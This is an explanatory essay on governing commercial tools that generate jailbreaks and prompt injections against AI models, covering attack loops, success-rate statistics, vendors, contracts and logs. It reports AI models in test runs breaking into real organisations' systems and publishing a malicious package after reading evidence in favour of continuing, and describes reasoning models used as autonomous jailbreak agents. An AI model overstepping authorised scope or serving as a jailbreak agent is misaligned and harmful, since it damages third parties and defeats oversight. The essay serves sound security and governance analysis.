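# Governing commercial tools that generate jailbreaks against AI models

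## What attack generators do and where they can be controlled

An attack generator is software, usually built around a language model, that writes and refines inputs meant to make another AI model break its own rules. Security companies sell attack generators to businesses that want to find weak points in their chatbots and AI agents before attackers do. The software works the same way on a customer's chatbot as on anyone else's. It needs an address to send text to and a goal to pursue, so a run that shows a bank how people could misuse its assistant will, with a different address, attack the assistant of a company that never agreed to a test. Governing this trade means finding where someone, such as a seller, a model developer or a court, can distinguish authorized tests from unauthorized attacks and stop the attacks.

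Most targets already have safeguards, which are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that developers use to prevent misuse of a model. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that makes a model do something its safeguards should prevent. The attacker is the user, and the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI agent that reads them while working for its user acts on them against the user's wishes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), attributes this weakness to language models taking in data and instructions through the same channel. NIST's glossary also counts some attacks by the user as prompt injection, but the narrower definition used here distinguishes harm to the user from harm to people outside the conversation.

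Red teaming is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Authorisation matters because technique alone doesn't distinguish a red team from a criminal, yet NIST's glossary omits it, describing only a structured effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. NIST also observes that ways of getting round safeguards are often common to different kinds of models and misuse. Attack generators are therefore almost inherently dual use, meaning useful for both protecting and attacking systems, because a generator good enough to be worth buying will probably also work against models the buyer isn't authorised to attack.

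### The loop

Most attack generators follow a similar cycle. The user names a target and a goal. An attacker model proposes an input, the target answers, and a judge (usually another language model, sometimes a simple classifier or a person) scores how well the answer meets the goal. The attacker model then revises its input based on the answer, the score or both, and the cycle repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

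The customer does very little of this work. In Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming*, the documentation for one commercial product, the user describes a test in plain English, without writing code, and an agent picks the attacks, scores the answers and files the results. The product comes with more than 100 attack strategies, more than 140 scoring methods and more than 260 ready-made harmful goals.

Generating jailbreaks may take even less than that. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave written instructions to four off-the-shelf reasoning models (models that work through a problem before they answer). Each then held unsupervised ten-turn conversations with nine widely used models, trying to get them to fulfil 70 harmful requests, and three language models judged the results. When the researchers put the same requests to the targets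 directly, even the weakest target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a fully harmful answer to only about 4% of them. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, 90% of the requests drew a fully harmful answer from at least one target.

The attackers differed a great deal. Qwen3 235B scored under 13%, partly because it disclosed its plans to the target and confused its own role. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped, citing ethical constraints, once it recognised that it had succeeded. All these models are old by now, but refusals still matter commercially because they make a model an unreliable attacker, which gives sellers a reason to offer models that don't refuse.

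### Attack success rate

Sellers and researchers mostly report results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of tested behaviours, in which the target's safeguards fail. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 forbidden requests 100 times, and the safeguards fail in 200 of the 10,000 attempts. The rate per attempt is 2%, but the share of requests that got through at least once could be anywhere from 2%, if all the failures came from the same two requests, to 100%, if every request got through at least once.

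If a tester tries each of 100 requests 100 times and 2% of the tries succeed, there are 200 successes, which could be spread across the requests in different ways. If every request has the same chance p of success on every try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here that is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, so roughly 87 of the requests get through. But the 200 successes could also all come from four requests that work half the time, in which case only 4% of the requests get through. Testers could truthfully report a 2% success rate in both cases, but an attacker who can automate retries will care much more about how many requests eventually succeed.

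Real targets tend to fall in between. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections beat Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so some attacks evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them. The quality of the attack also affects how quickly repeated attempts raise the success rate. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that success grows slowly (polynomially) with the number of answers sampled when the prompt contains no adversarial text, and exponentially when it does.

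The best-known number from Hagendorff and colleagues, an overall success rate of 97.14%, means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. In the same experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a fully harmful answer to two of the 70 requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. The success rate per answer was only 7.89% even for cybercrime, the category in which the attackers did best.

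Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found mismatches of this kind inside single published comparisons. One research team had reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival, but it had used the best of 392 sampled answers per request for its own method and a single answer for the rival. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an old Llama model 160 unaltered requests from another study, 50 times each, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 specialised methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge. A paid generator's capability gain is therefore whatever it adds beyond the means an attacker already has, which include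 repeating the same request.

The judge also makes errors. The reported success rate will on average be tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If a target really fails 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those failures but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers, the reported rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. The list of requests can mislead too. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. The original study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models in that category. A company that sells a tool for finding problems has no strong reason to look for these errors.

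Low success rates warrant the same suspicion. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that a run of 6,000 failed injection attempts did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Even for attackers no better than those, 6,000 straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of about one in 2,000, and a machine can easily make 2,000 attempts. Dziemian (2026) reported a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and no model was immune.

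Success can also be measured for each individual attack. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each generated attack many times against a fresh copy of the target and recording how often it works, on the grounds that attackers have limited time and money and so value reliable attacks. This is probably the most useful of these measures for a defender deciding what to fix first.

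### Who is involved, and what changes hands

Four parties have a stake in a run. The seller supplies the generator, and the customer chooses the target. The developer trained the target model and sets the terms for its use. The developer is often not the customer, since a bank that tests its own chatbot is usually also testing a model it rents from someone else. The bank can consent to an attack on its chatbot, but the developer's terms determine whether it can also consent to an attack on the underlying model. A jailbreak that works on the bank's chatbot may also work on other applications of the same model. The fourth party is the people whom misuse would harm, such as fraud victims or a user whose agent leaks her email, and they have not agreed to the run.

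A model developer can also supply the model that an attack tool runs on. In Dreadnode's quick-start instructions, the agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model.

How much the seller can see depends on what it sells. In a managed engagement, the seller's staff run the attacks under a contract and hand over the findings, and the customer may never use the generator. Dreadnode has done this kind of work; a VentureBeat comparison of what leading developers disclose about their models lists it among the outside testers. On a hosted platform, customers run the attacks through an account, and the seller's servers carry or at least record the traffic. Dreadnode's current product installs a program on the customer's machine but automatically sends the results, including individual prompts and answers, to the company's platform.

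Sellers of downloadable software may see nothing of how people use it after the download. The agent in Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* is an intermediate case. It requires an account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but its attack functions come from PyRIT, an open-source framework that people can also run separately. Promptfoo is another well-known tool that anyone can download.

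Some sellers offer access to models that do not refuse harmful requests. NIST describes the underlying technique as further training that removes a model's refusal behaviour. Anyone who can alter a model's parameters can attempt this, and anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. A customer can use such a model as the attacker in a loop, with less risk that it will break off as DeepSeek-R1 did. The customer can also skip the loop and ask the model the harmful question directly, in which case there is no target system whose owner could object.

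Established security companies have started to enter this market through acquisitions. At the beginning of November 2026, the large American company CrowdStrike announced an agreement to acquire Dreadnode. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put it at $95 million, alongside $400 million for Fiddler, whose software monitors AI agents. CrowdStrike expects both deals to close in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2027. It plans to build Dreadnode's technology into Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting AI agents, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). One acquisition is too little evidence to estimate the size of the market, but it moves an attack generator from a specialist start-up to a mainstream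 vendor, which may change both who buys such tools and who does the checking.

### Where control is possible

The earliest chance to control an attack generator is customer vetting, which means checking who a buyer is and what they are allowed to test before handing anything over. A firm that sells managed engagements does some of this almost by default, since it needs a contract and an agreed scope before it can start. A publisher of free software can vet users only when they download it.

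An attacker also needs access to the target model, and the model's developer can cut that off by closing the attacker's account. On the Gray Swan figures, an attacker cut off after ten attempts succeeds about half as often as one who gets 100. A developer that detects the repeated attempts early can therefore lower the attacker's success rate without changing the model. This may work less well against people who open new accounts. NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round query limits, though it was writing about the theft of models through repeated queries.

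A seller can also restrict which targets its generator will attack, for instance by asking customers to prove that they control the target's address. This is awkward because honest customers' chatbots vary widely, so the generator has to accept many kinds of target. Microsoft's agent accepts the connection details of a model, or any function that takes in text and returns text, and its instructions describe no check that the user owns the system being tested. Where the code is open, a user can also delete any check the seller adds.

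Logs help a seller spot misuse and give investigators evidence, provided that somebody reads them. They are also a hazard, because the records a defender needs would be useful to a thief too. Dreadnode's platform, for example, keeps the exact attack prompt and the target's answer for every finding, and customers can export the collection to retrain their models against it.

Decisions about publication cover both methods and results. Many of the strategies in Dreadnode's catalogue are named after methods from published research, so a seller that keeps its code closed makes attacks less convenient to run but does less to keep the methods secret. Results are published less consistently. VentureBeat reported in a 2026 comparison that Anthropic published success rates over repeated attempts and OpenAI published a single score, while neither Google nor Meta showed how success rates rise with repeated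 attempts. Outsiders with their own generators can fill some of that gap. VentureBeat also reported that when Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over longer conversations. Any rule that restricts attack generators to a model's own developer would also prevent tests like that one.

The law can punish a user who attacks a system without permission, a seller who knowingly equips that user, or an exporter who ships a tool to a forbidden destination. A prosecutor has to show what the user did, what the seller knew or where the tool went, depending on the offence. Most of that evidence would come from vetting records and logs, but a seller that wants to know as little as possible about its customers has a strong incentive not to keep them.

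## Gray Swan: vetted access, contracts and logging

Gray Swan, a start-up in Pittsburgh, attacks AI models for the companies that make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few sellers are better placed than Gray Swan to keep their attacks under control, because its best-known customers own the models being tested and can consent to the attacks, and it hosts many of the tests itself.

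### Shade and the arenas

Shade is Gray Swan's attack generator. The company's main sales page, *Your AI Systems Will Misbehave*, describes agents built on language models that attack a customer's model, AI agent or filter in the configuration the customer uses. Customers can have Shade run automatically whenever their programmers change the software. Gray Swan's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack* also recommends Shade to businesses that want regular tests and have no experts of their own.

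The Arena is a public website where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. Gray Swan relaunched it on 20 October with a $300,000 prompt-injection contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Almost any adult can enter. Under the terms Gray Swan had posted by June 2025, participants had to be at least 18, could hold only one account and could not take part from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba. They don't need technical training, and the top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. However, the leading models have become much harder to break since the Arena opened in 2024.

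Gray Swan also runs private arenas for model developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. Participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. For a related private red teaming service, the company picks people from the Arena's best performers, and it advertises in *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* that it chooses them for their results and not their résumés. Results are a good sign that someone can break a model, but weak evidence of what that person would do with a working attack. Gray Swan doesn't publish what else its vetting covers.

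Gray Swan adds the attacks that contestants discover in the Arena to the database behind Shade, its automated testing tool. A jailbreak found in a contest may therefore be part of a bank's routine test a month later.

### How the arenas contain an attack

Kahn's article lists the controls Gray Swan had in place in October 2026. The public Arena offers only models with safeguards. Agents act in simulated environments, which Gray Swan and outside testers attack to see whether an agent could escape. The company monitors what the agents do. A human participant has to drive each agent. If Gray Swan catches a participant ignoring an agent that misbehaves, it bars them from that competition and later ones.

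The choice of model and the simulated environment protect outsiders even if a participant behaves badly, because participants can reach only the systems that Gray Swan connects. The conduct rules work only if somebody notices a breach, and a ban does little to deter a person who can open another account under another name. Winners are easier to identify because they must give payment details to collect their money (Gray Swan paid through Stripe, a payments firm, in its *DEF CON 33* contest). But someone who came to practise for a real attack doesn't need to claim a prize.

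Simulation also doesn't contain a jailbreak, because a jailbreak is only text. In 2025 the rules of Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a weekly practice series, required participants to submit each message by hand and keep successful jailbreaks private until 30 days after the event. They also banned trying to identify the models behind the anonymous labels. Those rules give developers some time to respond, but they can't stop a participant from pasting a jailbreak into a commercial chatbot the same day. There are few enough leading chatbots that a participant could try them all.

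### Irregular's open connection

A simulated environment protects outsiders only while it is cut off from the internet. The firm Irregular tests how well unreleased models can hack. Its business differs from Gray Swan's, but it also relies on environments where AI agents can attack targets without harming anyone. In the summer of 2026, its customers discovered that some of these environments had been open to the internet.

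Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the fullest early account. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a different test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been asked to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

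In one exercise, Irregular's invented name for the target company matched a real website's domain. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library's security systems removed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

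The two firms' accounts differ on how far the problem went. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario and concentrates on the name clash, which the firm's background check had missed, whereas Anthropic counted three scenarios. The name clash explains only the first of these, but the open connection explains all three, so a better check on names would have left most of the danger in place. The Record also pointed out that Irregular's denial of any "sophisticated cyber action" conflicted with Anthropic's description of how far Mythos 5 had gone. Semafor reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, and Willison quoted another customer's statement blaming the same faulty setup.

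Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It changed its view in a follow-up assessment, where it described a fourth incident, from January 2026, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

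None of the original instructions specified which systems were in scope. Specifying this would probably have helped with some models, but the Mythos 5 result is a good reason not to rely on it. A firewall that blocks every address outside the exercise works regardless of the model's reasoning. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor, although the firm says realistic tests sometimes need it. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before running its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, so vetting in this market has begun to cover vendors as well as their customers.

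### What the contracts require

Outside the arenas, the customer chooses which system Shade targets, and Gray Swan has to rely more on its contract. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) and *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) both date from July of that year, before the Arena opened, and neither mentions Shade. Big customers probably sign separate, more extensive agreements. A buyer accepts the public terms simply by signing in, and those terms leave much unspecified.

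**Permitted targets.** Customers may use the services only for their internal business operations and may not break the law or violate anyone's rights. The acceptable use policy also forbids using the services to help gain unauthorised access to computer systems. There is no list of permitted targets, and no rule limits customers to testing their own systems. A customer who jailbreaks another company's public chatbot could argue that the access was authorised because the company invites everyone to use it.

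Other parts of the policy are too broad for a company in this business. It bans using the products to generate phishing attempts or to give instructions for making harmful substances, with no exception for authorised tests. Yet Gray Swan runs jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons to measure how well models resist them. Gray Swan must therefore be deciding case by case which uses to treat as breaches, and a customer can't tell from the text which those are.

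Gray Swan's terms do not require customers to show any document proving that they may attack a given target. A person who signs up on behalf of an organisation promises to have the authority to bind it, but that promise does not cover whether the organisation may attack the target. Customers also promise that they have all the rights they need to supply their input, which is defined broadly enough to include material the software receives from elsewhere. A lawyer could perhaps argue that this promise covers the target's answers.

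Gray Swan "may" monitor use and check it by automated or manual means, but has no duty to do so. It can suspend an account for fraud or illegal activity, or if the customer's use creates a security risk for Gray Swan, its other customers or its suppliers. The security-risk ground would protect a model developer that supplies Gray Swan, but the owner of an unrelated chatbot would have to show that the attack was illegal or broke the acceptable use policy.

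**Ownership and retention.** The customer owns what the software produces, which would include the attacks. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, Gray Swan may use both the inputs and the outputs to improve its services. The 2025 terms for Arena participants go further, granting Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share every submission for any purpose. The documents set no date for deleting attacks. Gray Swan's *Privacy Policy* (2024) lets the company keep personal information only as long as reasonably necessary, or longer if a lawsuit looks likely. Confidentiality duties lapse after five years, except for trade secrets.

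Superagent (2026), a smaller seller whose attack agents test customers' live AI systems, has a contract that fits the product much better. The customer promises that it is authorised to offer the system for testing, that it won't test other people's systems without permission and that the test breaks no third party's terms of service. Superagent can block tests of a particular system if it reasonably suspects unauthorised use, and can close the account at once if the promises prove false. The customer must also cover the costs if a third party sues because a test violated its terms or damaged its systems.

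Superagent's contract rules out any rights for people who haven't signed it, so the owner of a chatbot that a customer attacked without permission couldn't sue the customer for breaking its promise to Superagent. The promise is useful mainly to Superagent, which can point to it when someone complains.

Superagent's only technical barrier is requiring customers to enter login details or other settings for the system they want to test. This filters out very few people, because anyone can get login details for a public chatbot by opening an account. Requiring the customer to publish a one-time code at the target's address would be a stronger check, though it wouldn't show that the model's developer had agreed. Superagent runs some of its own attack agents on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so those developers could see part of the traffic and cut it off.

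### What a log can prove

If a customer lies about its authority, the seller's records may be the only way to find out. The table lists what a useful log would include.

| Entry | What to record | What it can help prove after misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The organisation, the person signed in and the payment details | Who had access, unless someone had stolen the account |
| Target | The exact address and version of the system | That the service attacked the victim's system |
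| Authorisation | Who gave permission, for which tests and until when | That the customer had no permission or went beyond it |
| Attempts | The time and text of every input and answer | That the run matches the victim's own records |
| Successes | The judge's verdict and any human check of it | What the customer and the seller could have known, and when |
| Exports | Who copied which attacks, and when | That the customer had a given attack before someone used it elsewhere |

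The log entry for exports matters most when the misuse happens outside the service. A customer can test its own chatbot with full authority, export the jailbreaks that worked and use them on a competitor's chatbot. All the log entries about the test would look proper. An export record would show that the customer had the jailbreak text, but another attacker might have found the same jailbreak independently, so an investigator would still need evidence from the competitor.

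A log is also poor evidence if the customer under suspicion can erase it. Superagent lets customers delete login details, test conversations and findings through its dashboard at any time. When a contract ends, it deletes the rest within 30 days unless it needs the data for a dispute or the law requires it to keep them. This protects privacy and leaves less for thieves to steal, but a customer who has misused the service can wipe the record before anybody complains. As a compromise, the seller could delete the text but keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each attack, along with its time and target. The seller could then confirm that an attack found later came from its service without storing a usable copy. However, the fingerprint would match only exact copies, so an attacker could defeat it by changing a single word.

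Somebody also has to read the log, and the Irregular case shows how hard that is. The runs had left transcripts, but neither company noticed the break-ins until Anthropic looked for them, and the two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. Irregular says the break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged just 1% of innocent runs would raise at least 100 false alarms for every real case. Ordinary security monitors wrongly flag a far larger share, because nearly all legitimate activity in a service that sells attacks looks like an attack.

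Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts that turned out to have internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

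Recording the authorised targets makes much of this easier. A program can compare the destination of every outgoing message with the approved list and block anything that doesn't match, without judging whether an attack looks suspicious. The list has to contain network addresses, not company names. Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real one, so a list of names would have allowed the attack on the real company.

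### A store of working attacks, and the filter built on it

A seller that keeps complete records accumulates a large collection of working attacks, and Gray Swan's is unusually large. Its sales pages listed 1.8 million Arena attempts in May 2026 and more than three million that November. In December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, possibly using a broader count. Most attempts fail, but participants in one month-long contest in 2025 produced about 60,000 successful violations of the models' rules, according to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Gray Swan advertises to customers that most of its attacks are still unpublished, which would also make the collection attractive to a thief.

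According to the same talk, 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models, depending on the model. At 15%, a thief with ten attacks would have about an 80% chance that at least one worked on a new target, if the attacks succeeded independently. They probably don't, since many share a technique, and the models in the talk are now old. Still, a thief with thousands of attacks wouldn't need to pick out the ones most likely to work.

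Gray Swan is also not the only holder of its attacks. Its private red-teaming customers receive reproducible transcripts and raw data, and its licence lets it share Arena submissions with partners. NIST has described a research partnership between Gray Swan, US and British government institutes and several model developers, based on data from one of the competitions. Each additional copy must also be protected. Thieves appear to be interested in this supply chain. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached its restricted Mythos model through a contractor's systems, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). That case concerned access to a model, and there is no public report of anyone stealing Gray Swan's attacks.

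Gray Swan invites outsiders to look for security flaws in its own products. Its *Security* page includes a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who report flaws in good faith and within its rules. The promise covers Gray Swan's platform and Arena but not third-party services, so it doesn't protect a customer who uses Shade to attack someone else's model.

The company has a strong commercial reason to keep the attacks anyway. It also sells Cygnal, a filter that blocks malicious inputs and unsafe outputs while a customer's AI system is running, and it trains Cygnal on attacks that work against the latest models. A customer can therefore buy Shade to find weaknesses and Cygnal to protect against them. This gives Gray Swan an interest in defence. It also has a good reason to guard its unpublished attacks, since a leak would help both criminals and rival filter makers.

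The same arrangement gives Gray Swan a reason to make the problem look big. Each vulnerability that Shade reports is a reason to buy Cygnal, so Gray Swan has even less reason than other sellers to look for false alarms in Shade's results. Gray Swan claims that Cygnal has the highest block rate and the lowest false-alarm rate on the market, but gives no figures with the claim. Because the attacks are kept secret, defenders who don't buy Cygnal may not learn about them until they become public.

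Gray Swan does publish results that are unfavorable to some of its customers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are both customers, and in November 2026 Gray Swan's tracker estimated a 5.7% chance that one jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. A buyer who wants to know whether Shade's results are exaggerated, or whether Cygnal works as well as advertised, would do better to test the same system with a generator from a company that doesn't sell the filter.

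## Promptfoo and other freely downloadable tools

Gray Swan can suspend an account and Superagent can block a test because customers reach their attacks through an online service. Promptfoo, a popular free attack generator, runs on the user's computer, and anyone can install it with one command. The company publishes the code under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence doesn't restrict what users may attack. The company could put stricter terms on later versions, but people could keep using the copies they already have.

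Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company behind Promptfoo in 2024. They wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that by March 2026 the company had grown to 23 people and more than 350,000 developers had used the software. That month OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. The companies didn't disclose the price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Both promised to keep developing the free version, which is offered along with two paid editions for larger organisations.

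### What Promptfoo can still see and refuse

Promptfoo's software always sends attacks straight from the user's machine to the target. Writing the attacks and judging the answers can happen on that machine or on the company's servers. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, both happen on the servers if users haven't connected their own model. The company then receives the user's email address, the user's description of the application, each attack it has to judge, and the target's answer. If users connect their own model, Promptfoo usually receives only usage statistics, such as which types of attack they ran, and they can switch most of those off.

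Some attacks always need the company's servers in the free edition. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each testing for a particular kind of failure. More than 100 depend on those servers, including nearly all the plugins that try to get seriously harmful content, such as help with chemical weapons. Several of the more elaborate jailbreak strategies are also available only from the servers. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* calls the harmful-content group "unaligned", which suggests that the models behind it will write attacks that ordinary commercial models often refuse to write.

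Promptfoo could therefore cut a user off from some of its most useful attacks. The user could still run the remaining plugins, which include public collections of harmful requests and a plugin that tries whatever requests the user supplies. Losing access to the servers would make attacks less convenient and probably less effective, but it wouldn't stop them.

The company would also struggle to know whom to cut off. It learns the target's address only if the user enters it in certain set-up or test forms. Otherwise it has to rely on the user's description of the application, which a dishonest user can invent. Promptfoo therefore can't reliably check target addresses against an approved list, which would have prevented Irregular's break-ins. The software contacts a company server to record users' consent before they run harmful plugins. That record might help show that users knew what they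 were doing, but not that the target's owner had agreed.

The free edition is also limited to 10,000 requests to targets a month, according to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. The company sets the limit because the models on its servers cost money to run. The limit is still high enough for an attacker, since it would allow 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. Repeated attempts can raise the success rate sharply, as they did in Gray Swan's benchmark. Requests count towards the limit even when users run their own models, but users who exceed it face only a warning or, in some cases, a block on the company's servers.

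Other software makers can also reduce what Promptfoo sees. Microsoft includes Promptfoo in GenAIScript, a scripting tool, and turns off remote attack generation by default. Promptfoo's own On-Premise edition runs every plugin on the customer's servers and sends the company no data. Buyers of that edition have to arrange a contract, so Promptfoo knows who they are but can't see what they do. The company may see attacks from free users but have only an email address to identify the users.

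Promptfoo's records could help an investigator. Its privacy notice (Promptfoo, 2026) allows the company to use personal information to investigate cyberattacks and to share it with the police. Someone who ran an attack with the default settings may have left an email address, an IP address and the text of the attack, though a careful attacker would leave much less.

### OpenAI's stricter rules for its own service

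OpenAI also runs a red-teaming service for enterprise customers, with tighter conditions than Promptfoo's. Under OpenAI's *Red teaming* page, customers may submit only code and other assets that they "own or are expressly authorized to test". They also need OpenAI's written permission before using the service to look for flaws in anyone else's code. These terms are clearer than Gray Swan's public terms, but they are still only rules, and the page doesn't explain how customers should prove their authority. The extra permission comes from OpenAI, not from the owner of the code.

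The same page recommends Promptfoo to people who want an open-source tool, but does not apply the condition to it. Someone OpenAI would refuse as a customer can therefore download a different attack generator that OpenAI owns.

OpenAI doesn't offer its strongest attack generator to either group. It trained GPT-Red to break other models and keeps it internal so that malicious users can't use its abilities, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Offering Promptfoo for free while withholding GPT-Red is consistent if Promptfoo gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere and GPT-Red would give them a lot. That would become harder to defend if OpenAI used GPT-Red's methods to improve Promptfoo's free attacks.

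### PyRIT, garak and Jailbreaker

The makers of other free tools have even less control. PyRIT is a Microsoft framework that Munoz and Minnich (2024) designed to work with any model or platform and to help red teams find new jailbreaks. NVIDIA's garak scans models for weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data leaks. Developers can use it without being security specialists, and the software company Red Hat published a tutorial for them, Aracan's *Red team your AI model with garak* (2026).

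Jailbreaker is a newer tool from the security firm SpecterOps. Gupta's *Jailbreaker* (2026) presents it as an application that people can copy, start and point at a model without writing their own testing code. Techzine's *SpecterOps* describes it as open source. The licence information for the other three tools in the table comes from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

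| Tool | Licence | What the maker hosts | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | MIT | Many of the attack-writing and judging functions | No limit on targets in the licence; 10,000 free requests a month |
| PyRIT | MIT | Nothing essential, though Microsoft offers a hosted agent built on it | No limit on targets in the licence; the hosted agent accepts only certain targets in Microsoft's cloud |
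| garak | Apache 2.0 | Nothing essential | No limit on targets in the licence |
| Jailbreaker | Open source, but the launch article names no licence | Nothing essential | A general SpecterOps notice tells users to get authorisation first |

Microsoft's hosted agent has the most useful restriction in the table. It can attack only models deployed through Microsoft's cloud services and agents in the customer's own project there. This stops customers from simply entering the address of a stranger's chatbot, and Microsoft doesn't have to review any paperwork. But customers can still reuse a successful jailbreak elsewhere, and the local version of the agent lacks the restriction, so it mainly limits people who choose the hosted version.

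In a notice covering all its open-source tools, SpecterOps tells users to "obtain proper authorization before use". The notice might make it harder for a user to plead ignorance in court, but the company has no way of knowing whether anyone follows it.

### Is open release worth the loss of control?

Supporters of open release argue that it lets many more people test their systems. Teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 use Promptfoo, but a free tool probably matters most to small firms that couldn't pay for a managed engagement. The Agent Security Index compared six commercial platforms in November 2026, and only Enkrypt AI published its prices. It offered a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. Attackers benefit from free access too. The Fortune 500 figure doesn't show how many of those firms fixed the weaknesses they found.

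Supporters also argue that open tools benefit from outside scrutiny. SpecterOps' *Our commitment to community* argues more generally that security improves when knowledge flows freely. There is some evidence of this with PyRIT, which Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tested for gaps in its coverage of threats to AI agents. Outsiders can also read an open tool's scoring rules and look for mistakes that would cause false alarms.

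Promptfoo is harder to scrutinise than its licence suggests. Its code is public, but the models that write many of the most harmful attacks are on the company's servers, where outsiders can't examine them. Keeping them there also lets the company deny suspicious users access, a power it would lose if it released the models for inspection.

The first objection to open release is that nobody vets the users. The usual reply is that vetting one tool's users would achieve little while other tools remain free to download. The Agent Security Index lists ten open-source tools, and Hagendorff and colleagues jailbroke models without a specialised one. This reply is good for software that packages published methods, which probably adds little to what attackers can already do, but weak for a new method that attackers don't already have.

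A tool could also help attackers just by saving them work, even if it contains no new techniques. Gupta argues that much of the pain in jailbreak testing comes from keeping track of targets, prompts and results, and Jailbreaker automates that work. But much of what it automates is of little use to a criminal, who needs a jailbreak that works and doesn't need to compare it with a baseline or show a colleague the evidence. The automated retries would probably help a criminal most, and those are easy to program.

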